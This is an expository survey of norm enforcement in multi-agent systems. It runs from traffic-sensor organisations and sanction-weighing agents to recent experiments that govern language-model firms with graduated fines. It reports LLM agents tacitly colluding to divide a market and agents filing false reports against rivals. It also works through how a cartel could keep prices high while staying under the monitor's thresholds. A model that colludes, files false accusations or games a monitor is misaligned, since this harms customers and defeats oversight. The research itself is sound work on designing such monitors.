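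Testerink's 2012 design gives each stretch of road its own organisation, with sensors that detect a car's identity, lane and speed. Earlier systems had also divided environments into places, or divided agents' activities into separate interactions such as sales. Dividing by interaction doesn't suit roads, because a driver can speed on an empty road. Dividing by place is more natural, but it doesn't fully cover norms that concern more than one place. In an example that Testerink takes from earlier work, a factory lets agents work longer without a break in quiet rooms than in noisy ones. If an agent moves from a quiet room to a noisy one halfway through a shift, neither room's rules cover the whole period.

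What two organisations have to tell each other depends on the norm. Suppose segment A leads into segment B:

| Norm | What A knows | What B knows | What one must send the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't exceed 100 km/h at any sensor in B | Nothing relevant | The car's speed | Nothing |
| After A's last sign, slow to 70 by the next sign | That the car has the obligation | The car's speed at the next sign | The obligation or the speed |
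| Don't average more than 100 km/h between the two signs | When the car passed A's sign | When it passed B's sign | The car's identity and one of the times |

The two organisations can detect a violation of the last norm only by combining their observations. If the signs are 2 kilometres apart and the car takes a minute to travel between them, it averaged 120 km/h, but a driver who brakes at both sensors breaks no local rule.

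In the middle case, the designer can have A send the obligation to B or have B send its observations back to A. Sending the obligation is usually better, because B can then judge the car on the spot. If B sends its observations, it has to report on every car or find out which ones A needs to know about.

Messages also take time. If each organisation passes observations only to its neighbours, a verdict may have to wait until an observation has crossed the entire network. An organisation can impose a fine after that delay, but it can't wait that long to decide whether to block an action, which is one reason the 2012 language leaves out regimentation. Two simpler reasons are that an organisation can't reverse a car's movements and that checking every norm after each action would take too much computation.

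Testerink's 2017 thesis returns to prevention and treats it as a control problem. Two local controllers may try to change the same situation in incompatible ways, for example if one lowers a speed limit to ease a jam while its neighbour raises one to clear a queue. Testerink proves that the proposed monitors detect every violation that can in principle be detected at run time, and that the controllers can enforce every norm that is enforceable in principle. These results depend on the model's assumptions about what the organisations can observe and communicate. They don't help if two authorities are forbidden to exchange the identities of cars, because some violations of the average-speed norm are then undetectable.

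In a survey of norm monitoring, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018) contrast systems that have one central observer with those in which several monitors share their observations. Sharing avoids the central bottleneck, but the designer must then decide what each monitor may disclose. A designer who cares about privacy should therefore prefer norms that one organisation can check alone, even if they are slightly cruder.

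### Cyclists at a red light

Frank Dignum, who had worked on both Grossi's logic and the 2010 crisis paper, doubted that any of this captured how norms work in practice. He raised these doubts in *Implementing Norms: Why is it so difficult?*, a talk abstract in the workshop notes *Engineering Multi-Agent Systems*, edited by Baldoni, Müller and colleagues (2016). He asks why one can't simply add a "norms module" to an agent, and answers with the example of cyclists in Amsterdam.

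Cyclists are supposed to stop at red lights, but an observer could not infer this rule from their behaviour. Dignum suggests that they treat a red light as a signal to check for traffic, and stop if they can't cross safely. They also stop if they see a police officer, or to set a good example if children are waiting. A cyclist may do what the others do, and a teacher leading a class by bicycle will always wait. The effect of the norm thus depends on the situation, on other people's behaviour and on the cyclist's role.

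Norms also conflict, and a fixed ranking doesn't settle the conflict. Suppose the cyclist is late for a meeting where they intend to ask their boss for a promotion. They may decide to ride through the red light unless a police officer is nearby. In that case they stop because being fined would take longer than waiting for the light, even though the traffic rule is no more important than before. The cyclist's plan determines which norm they break, so a module that filters finished plans acts too late.

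One could go further than Dignum and say that a coded check loses the purpose of a norm. The light is there to prevent collisions, but a rule that counts crossing on red as a violation treats a careful cyclist at an empty junction the same as one who rides into traffic. Ana's violation in the crisis example is similar, since the evacuation she failed to order had already been ordered twice.

Engineers have a good reply to part of this objection. Dignum is mainly discussing how to build agents that behave as people do, whereas a normative organisation is outside the agents and doesn't need to reproduce their reasoning. It has to determine whether the cyclist crossed on red, not why. If the cyclist stops only because a fine would take too long, the approach has still succeeded, since the sanction worked on someone with no respect for the norm. Dignum accepts that a module for checking plans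 is enough where norms serve as constraints that agents may sometimes break. The objection is stronger against systems meant to produce realistic social behaviour.

The work on context offers a weaker reply about purpose. A designer can write the norm as "do not cross dangerously" and use counts-as rules to define what is dangerous, for example crossing on red while a car is approaching. The norm then stays close to its purpose, and the organisation can amend the definition when someone discovers a bad case. But the sensors still have to detect the approaching car, and a person has to notice when the definition is wrong, because the program only applies the definition to events and can't check it against the norm's purpose. Anscombe's customer, who had potatoes delivered for an amateur film, would still receive a bill until a person changed the rule.

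## Agents that weigh the sanction, from norm-aware programs to language models (from 2012)

A sanction influences an agent's choice only if the agent expects it before acting and would lose more from the sanction than it would gain from the violation. A cyclist who stops at a red light only when a police officer is nearby has weighed the fine against the wait. Agents in the early Utrecht programs did not make this comparison. Since 2012, researchers have built agents that do, at first using priorities set by a programmer. The most recent ones are language models whose prompts describe the fines.

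### A truck that accepts the penalty

In 2012, Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan introduced N-2APL, a programming language for norm-aware agents, which can represent norms and sanctions and consider them when choosing what to do. It extends 2APL, a language in which agents have beliefs, goals and plans. In *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues connected N-2APL to 2OPL, a later language related to the 2008 organisation language. Their version of 2OPL has no counts-as rules. Its norms are obligations and prohibitions, each with a condition that activates it and a sanction for breaking it.

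They tried the combination on GeoSense, a game in which pursuers search a map for a truck carrying radioactive waste. Two of its norms are:

- The truck must not enter a certain area. If it does, it loses 500 points.
- When a coordinator places a virtual coin for a pursuer, the pursuer must take a radiation reading at that spot within 15 seconds. If it doesn't, it loses 300 points.

The agents and the organisation communicate through a tuple space, a shared store of facts that any connected program can read and add to. Programs can also ask the store to notify them about certain kinds of fact. The second norm works as follows:

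1. A coordinator places a coin, which becomes a fact in the store.
2. The organisation finds that the norm's condition now holds. It adds an obligation to the store, with the pursuer's name, the deadline and the sanction.
3. The store notifies the pursuer, which adopts the obligation as a goal with a deadline.
4. If there is no reading when the deadline passes, the organisation reduces the pursuer's score.

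In the 2008 language, the agents didn't need to know the norms. Here the agent learns what it must do and what it will lose if it doesn't, so it can choose whether to comply.

It chooses by means of priorities, which the programmer assigns to goals and sanctions alike. The truck's program has three, and a lower number means a higher priority:

| Goal or sanction | Priority |
|---|---|
| Reach position (2,2) within two minutes | 3 |
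| Avoid losing 500 points | 4 |
| Drop part of the load within one minute | 5 |

The truck would enter the forbidden area and accept the penalty if that were the only route to (2,2), but not just to drop its load. The agent decides this by building a schedule from the estimated duration of each plan. All plans in the schedule must finish by their deadlines, and higher-priority plans displace lower-priority ones.

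The agent abandons any plan that can't finish in time. Dybalova and colleagues reason that once a deadline has passed, the sanction is certain, so continuing would be irrational. This is right for an agent that cares only about the sanction, but it could be a serious flaw where late compliance still has value, as with an evacuation that starts five minutes late.

The priorities rank goals and sanctions but don't measure how much each one matters. The truck's list names the sanction of losing 500 points, so raising the penalty to 5,000 would have no effect unless the programmer also ranked the new penalty higher. Several minor goals together also can't outweigh a sanction that ranks above each of them. The agent also assumes that a violation will always be sanctioned. This is reasonable in GeoSense, where the organisation can read every relevant fact in the store, but not in systems where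 some violations go unnoticed.

### Agents that sanction one another

In GeoSense the organisation still does all the detecting and punishing. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* gives these tasks to the agents. It adopts a model with five roles: a detector notices conduct that a norm covers, an evaluator judges it and picks a sanction, an executor applies the sanction, a controller assesses whether past sanctions worked, and a legislator revises the rules. The case study implements the first three. An agent can fill several roles, and agents can differ in how they fill the same role.

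In a short example in its language, NPL(s), an agent called Alice has three seconds to achieve a goal. If she fails, a sanction rule calls for a fine unless she is in an emergency. Another agent, Bob, then has two seconds to apply the fine, and if he doesn't, another rule calls for his removal from the system.

The emergency exception is part of the sanction rule, so Alice has still violated her obligation but is not sanctioned. The 2008 language couldn't express this directly because its sanction rules could test only institutional facts. Bob, like the station guard, has duties that also need enforcing. The regress of enforcers stops with him because the environment, rather than a third agent, carries out the removal.

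The case study is a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yoghurt and milk. A "unit" agent runs each filling station and monitors a "valve" agent, which estimates how fast the liquid flows. If the valve agent's record of accurate filling falls below a threshold, the unit agent makes it adjust its estimate. After three consecutive errors, the unit agent starts the valve's cleaning procedure. After five, the agent in charge of the plant can stop sending orders to that station or ask a person to repair it. The study illustrates the design and has no performance results.

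All of these sanctions work even if the valve agent doesn't consider them when deciding what to do. Cleaning a clogged valve fixes the problem, and sending orders elsewhere protects the customer. A sanction that repairs or contains the damage therefore works even on agents that no fine could deter. The design does assume that executors are obedient, which is plausible in a factory where one owner programs all the agents, but less so among competitors.

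### When breaking the rule pays

Suppose a violation gains an agent *g*, the organisation detects it with probability *p*, and the fine is *f*. On average the violation costs *p* times *f*, so it pays if

g > p × f

With a ticket at 3 credits and a fine of 10, fare-dodging pays when the chance of detection is below 30%. At 20%, a passenger who dodges the fare a hundred times saves 300 credits and pays about 200 in fines. The threshold shifts when the details change:

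| Situation | Fare-dodging pays if detection is below |
|---|---|
| Fine of 10 | 30% |
| Fine of 10, and the passenger must also buy the ticket | 23% |
| Fine of 50 | 6% |
| Fine of 10, but the passenger has only 5 credits | 60% |
| Fine of 10, and inspectors wrongly fine 10% of honest passengers | 40% |

The fourth case limits how far a designer can rely on large fines, because a passenger with 5 credits can't lose more than 5. In the last case, an agent that buys a ticket may still be fined. If *q* is the chance of this, an agent gains by breaking the norm when g > (p − q) × f. Wrongful fines are unfair, and they also weaken the incentive to comply.

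The 2008 definition assumed full observation, so *p* was 1 and a fine of 4 would deter a passenger who made this calculation. A monitor that misses some violations makes the calculation harder for both sides, because the agent acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. According to *An Agent-Centric Perspective*, Fagundes and colleagues built self-interested agents that compare the expected results of obeying and violating a norm, including the loss from a sanction and the probability of detection. Their enforcement mechanism observes the agents and the state of the system imperfectly.

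A designer can restore deterrence by raising either *p* or *f*. Raising the fine is cheaper, since more inspections cost money and announcing a higher fine costs almost nothing. With a fine of 20 instead of 10, a detection rate of just over 15% is enough. But a higher fine also does more harm to anyone fined by mistake, so an institution with an unreliable monitor has good reason to improve the monitor first.

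### Finding the right sanction

The inequality covers one agent making one decision. With several agents, each one's gain may depend on what the others do. For example, a driver gains by jumping a queue only if other drivers are waiting in it. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, a designer looks for rules under which self-interested participants produce the result the designer wants. Bulling and Dastani applied this approach to norms and sanctions in *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016).

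Bulling and Dastani describe agents' preferences in linear temporal logic, the logic of sequences of states, or runs. For instance, a passenger might most prefer a run in which it reaches the train and is never fined, then any other run in which it reaches the train. A fine gives this passenger a reason to buy a ticket, but gives none to a passenger whose only preference is to reach the train. Formulas of this logic don't contain probabilities, so they can't express the 30% threshold.

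With the framework, a designer can ask whether a given set of norms and sanctions has the intended effect on rational agents and, if not, whether any set does. The answers depend on Nash equilibria, situations in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Bulling and Dastani show that these problems lie at the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of computational problems by difficulty. First-level problems include deciding whether there is a solution that can be checked quickly. Higher-level problems nest such questions, for example whether some choice works against every possible response. All known methods may need exponential time in the worst case, so a designer can expect exact answers for small systems but not for a city's traffic.

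Another option is to start with a plausible sanction and adjust it. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020), in *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems*, note that designers can hardly specify in advance norms that work in every circumstance. The earlier *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) describes a mechanism that learns from the running system. It uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one thing depends on others, to estimate how obeying or violating a norm affects the system's objectives. Two search strategies then use the network and some knowledge of the agents' preferences to choose a new sanction. In a traffic simulator, both converged faster than strategies that lacked this information.

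Learning whether a norm achieves its objectives, as well as whether agents obey it, helps to distinguish two kinds of failure. A higher fine may help if drivers ignore a speed limit. But if they obey it and traffic still jams, the limit itself is the problem, and a higher fine would not fix it.

### A public graph of warnings, fines and suspensions

In January 2026, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, a group centred on Sapienza University of Rome and the research company DEXAI, proposed institutions of this kind for agents built on language models. They argue in *Institutional AI* (2026) that training and written instructions can't guarantee good behaviour, because a capable agent may override them when they conflict with its goal. They borrow a distinction from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, in which a norm specifies who must do what under which conditions, and a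 rule adds an "or else", a sanction for not complying. In their view, training and prompts provide only norms, so an institution outside the agent has to supply the sanction.

Their proposal is a governance graph. Its states are the standings an agent can have, such as "active" or "suspended", and its transitions lead from one standing to another. A function determines each move:

δ(current state, observed signal) = next state

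For example, δ(Active, sign of collusion) = Warning, and δ(Warning, sign of collusion) = Fined. Each state can restrict what the agent may do, and each transition has a triggering condition and a waiting period before it can apply to the same agent again.

A public file, the manifest, lists the states, transitions and sanctions. A program called the Oracle looks for the signals in publicly observable behaviour, and another, the Controller, imposes the consequences. Pierucci and colleagues compare graphs with different numbers of states. If the only states are "active" and "suspended", a small pricing anomaly brings the same penalty as a blatant cartel. Extra states allow a graduated response but make the graph harder to calibrate and understand.

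Much of this corresponds to the parts of a counts-as system:

| Governance graph | Counterpart in the 2008 language |
|---|---|
| Output, prices and market shares | Brute facts |
| Threshold at which the Oracle reports a probable violation | Counts-as rule |
| A standing such as "Warning" or "Fined" | Institutional fact |
| Deduction from a firm's profit | Sanction |
| Transition that depends on the previous standing | None |

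The Oracle's half is effectively a counts-as system, since sustained concentration of a market counts as a probable violation. The main difference from the 2008 language is that a warning in the graph lasts until it expires or a further offence replaces it. Institutional facts don't persist in the 2008 language, so a warning would disappear as soon as the market looked competitive, and the next offence would be treated as a first one. The graph can therefore penalise repeat offenders more heavily without formulas about the past.

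Time alone can also change an agent's standing, whereas the 2008 definition has steps only for agents' actions. Suspension combines the two traditional methods of control, sanction and regimentation, because it punishes past conduct by making further conduct impossible for a while.

### Two firms, two products and three regimes

A companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tested a four-step graph, from Active through Warning and Fined to Suspended, on language models that run competing firms. The firms competed in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that language models in such a market divided the market between them, each specialising in one product, although nobody had told them to collude and they couldn't exchange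 messages.

The figures from that earlier study show why this is tempting. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. Firm 1 makes product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and firm 2's costs are the reverse. Solving the model gives:

| | Competition | Divided market |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's output of its cheaper product | 47 | 60 |
| Each firm's output of the other product | 27 | 0 |
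| Price of each product | 63 | 70 |
| Each firm's profit per round | 1,444 | 1,800 |

"Competition" here means the Nash equilibrium. Dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 per round. The paper's deterrence condition has the same form as the one for fare-dodgers: the probability of a sanction times its size must be at least the gain from colluding. The first-level fine is 35% of a round's profit, or 630 in this example, so collusion is still profitable if the chance of a fine is below 56%. At the top rate of 100%, that threshold falls to 20%.

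The experiment compared three regimes:

- Ungoverned: each agent's instructions are to maximise its firm's long-run profit.
- Constitutional: the prompt also contains a fixed text that prohibits collusion, market division and restricting output, and warns that decisions may be monitored. No penalties follow.
- Institutional: the Oracle and Controller apply the graph. Each round, the prompt contains the firm's current standing, any penalties and advice on how to recover.

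The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small, fast models from 2025. Each competed against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which made six pairings. With 15 runs per pairing, there were 90 runs in each regime.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.5 for two equal firms and 1 for a monopoly. They measured specialisation by how unevenly a firm spreads its output across the two products. Each measure's "excess" is the proportion by which it exceeds the competitive level. They used these excesses to assign each run a collusion tier, from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). In the worked example, a fully divided market has an excess concentration of 0.86 and an excess specialisation of 2.67, and either is enough for tier 4.

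| Measure | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Excess specialisation (higher of the two firms) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The effects of the institution are large, all above the conventional threshold of 0.8 standard deviations. Compared with the ungoverned regime, the mean tier fell by 1.28 standard deviations, concentration by 1.05 and specialisation by 1.51. Compared with the constitutional regime, the falls were 1.21, 0.92 and 1.50. The mean tier fell in all six pairings. Treating each pairing as a single observation gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest this test can produce with six pairs.

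The written constitution had no consistent effect. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast, but the tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. This fits the incentive condition, since a warning without a penalty does not reduce the gain from colluding.

The institution issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took at least one enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs. It suspended firms only 12 times, and rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the firms hadn't shown signs of coordination for long enough. The number of fines shows that announcing the penalties wasn't enough to deter the firms. They seem to have changed course after the institution acted, or to have kept paying.

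The delay before sanctions helps explain this. In runs with any enforcement, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, and the first step on the ladder is a warning that costs nothing. In the worked example, two firms that divide the market for four rounds gain about 1,424 each, more than twice the first fine. The deterrence condition compares the expected sanction with the gain from a single round, so it is too lenient whenever firms can collude for several rounds before the institution responds.

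### Do the fines bind?

A fine leaves a real firm with less money for wages and investment, but a language model has no money, and the simulation just subtracts one number from another. The fine mattered in the experiment because the agent's instructions were to maximise profit, just as the 500 points affected the GeoSense truck's choices because a programmer had ranked them. An agent instructed to gain market share at any cost might ignore the same fine.

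This objection limits how far the result generalises, but the approach could still be useful. In a real market, the fine would fall on the company that runs the agent. That company cares about money and can change the agent's instructions or replace the model, so the incentive would work through the company even if the model itself did not respond to fines.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the fines. Unlike the constitutional prompts, the institutional ones included each firm's standing, updated every round, and advice to diversify across products. A fourth group that received these notices but lost no profit would separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

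### A cartel that passes the test

The Oracle checks for concentration and specialisation, and the collusion tiers use the same two measures. Both are signs of a divided market, but customers are harmed by the high price. Firms could therefore avoid showing either sign and still charge that price.

In the worked example, suppose each firm makes 35 units of its cheaper product and 25 of the other. Total output of each product is 60, the same as in the divided market, so the price is again 70 instead of the competitive 63. Each firm earns 1,550 per round, 106 more than under competition. But concentration is 0.51 and specialisation 0.17, both below their competitive levels of 0.54 and 0.27, so the run would be in tier 0, "no evidence" of collusion. The Oracle has two other signals, for firms that change their output in step or keep it too similar. These might catch this pair, depending on the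 thresholds, but the tiers would still miss it.

The threshold for recovery leaves a smaller gap. One condition for regaining good standing is a concentration of 0.65 or less, about 21% above the competitive level in the example. The institutional runs had an average excess of 18%. The two figures may be close by coincidence, since individual runs varied widely, but we would expect a similar result if firms reduced concentration just enough to satisfy the rule.

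The published results cover concentration, specialisation and profit but not prices or total output, so they don't show whether firms did anything like this. Profit was 16% lower than in the ungoverned regime, but fines account for some of that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds, and they propose testing institutions for such loopholes. Adding price to the outcome measures would be a simple start. The experiment shows that the institution greatly reduced market division, its stated target, but not that customers paid less.

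### Language models as judges

A counts-as rule needs conditions that a program can test, so its author has to specify beforehand what observable behaviour counts as identifying yourself or colluding. A language model can instead read the norm and a description of what happened, and classify whether the norm was violated. In effect, this replaces the list of rules with a single rule that whatever the model classifies as a violation counts as one. The model could recognise an exception that nobody had written down, such as a delivery of potatoes for an amateur film, but it also makes mistakes.

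Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on everyday norms such as queueing and not littering. Each model answered eight questions about each of 30 short stories, including what the norm was, whether someone had broken it and whether anyone had scolded the violator. It then did the same for comic strips of the stories. The average error rate was 4.7% for text and 16.4% for images. GPT-4o did best, with error rates of 1.25% for text and 7.5% for images.

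The models were least accurate on stories in which someone punishes bystanders for failing to punish a violator. Their median accuracy was 75% on these stories and 95.8% on stories about ordinary violations. An institution that used such models to supervise its enforcers would therefore be relying on them for a task at which they were less accurate than at detecting the original offence. However, all five models are now old, and the figures cover all eight questions, not only the detection of violations.

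A more recent test comes closer to how a normative organisation would use a judge. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated language-model agents that marketed products on social media, ran competing chatbots or fished in a shared lake. The norms came from real policies and included vague ones, such as a ban on deceptive claims. GPT-5 Mini judged whether each agent had broken them. Its verdicts matched those of a more expensive judge based on GPT-5.4 for 81–89% of agents, depending on the environment, and it missed violations more often than it reported false ones. The disagreements are not necessarily all errors by GPT-5 Mini, since GPT-5.4 can also be wrong.

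Errors of this size need not prevent deterrence. Suppose a judge examines every passenger, catches 90% of fare-dodgers and wrongly accuses 5% of honest passengers. Then p − q is 0.85, and any fine above about 3.5 credits makes a 3-credit ticket the better choice. But the judge can still be unfair. If 20 of 1,000 passengers dodge the fare, it correctly accuses 18 of them and wrongly accuses 49 others, so most of the fines go to honest people. A designer who uses such a judge needs an appeal or a second check, especially if violations are rare.

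Verification also becomes harder. A hand-written rule always gives the same verdict on the same facts, so a model checker can work out its consequences. No such rule describes a language model's verdicts. A designer could have the model checker try both verdicts at every step, which would still allow a proof that every *verdict* of "violation" leads to a fine, but not that every actual violation does.

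Judging every action with a large model takes a lot of compute, so Ye and Steinhardt let agents report one another and used a much smaller model to check the reports. As in the yoghurt plant, the agents detect violations themselves, but here they are not all assumed to cooperate. Half the agents in each simulation were inclined to break the norms, and some of these also filed false reports against competitors. A mechanism that removed every reported agent could remove compliant agents almost as fast as violators. In the incentive condition, *q* was then close to *p*, so obeying the norms hardly protected an agent.

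Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling a report:

| Mechanism | What happens after a report |
|---|---|
| Naive | The system removes the reported agent |
| Checked | The small model checks the report, and the system removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation |
| Backfire | As in Checked, but the system removes the reporter if the model rejects the report |
| RepVote | The report counts in proportion to the reporter's reliability, and a check takes place once the total is high enough |
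| EscRepVote | As in RepVote, but each false report costs more reliability than the one before |

In RepVote, an agent with *v* confirmed and *w* false reports has a reliability of (2 + v) / (3 + v + w). A new agent starts at 2/3, just enough for its report alone to trigger a check. After two confirmed and two false reports, its reliability is 0.57. EscRepVote replaces *w* with a penalty that grows faster, so an agent can't keep its influence by mixing true and false reports. If the first false report counts as 3 and the second as 6, the same agent's reliability falls to 0.29.

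The comparison covered 12 combinations of environment and type of misbehaving agent, and scored each mechanism on how well it removed violators while sparing compliant agents. It didn't measure whether the threat of removal deterred violations. Checking reports improved on the naive mechanism in all 12 cases, even with a very small model as the checker. EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of them.

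Backfire scored best in several cases where agents had instructions to misuse reports, but in one other case it did worse than removing agents at random. Honest agents sometimes make inaccurate reports, and the checker sometimes rejects accurate ones. Backfire removes the reporter either way, so the system can lose an agent that was trying to uphold the norm.
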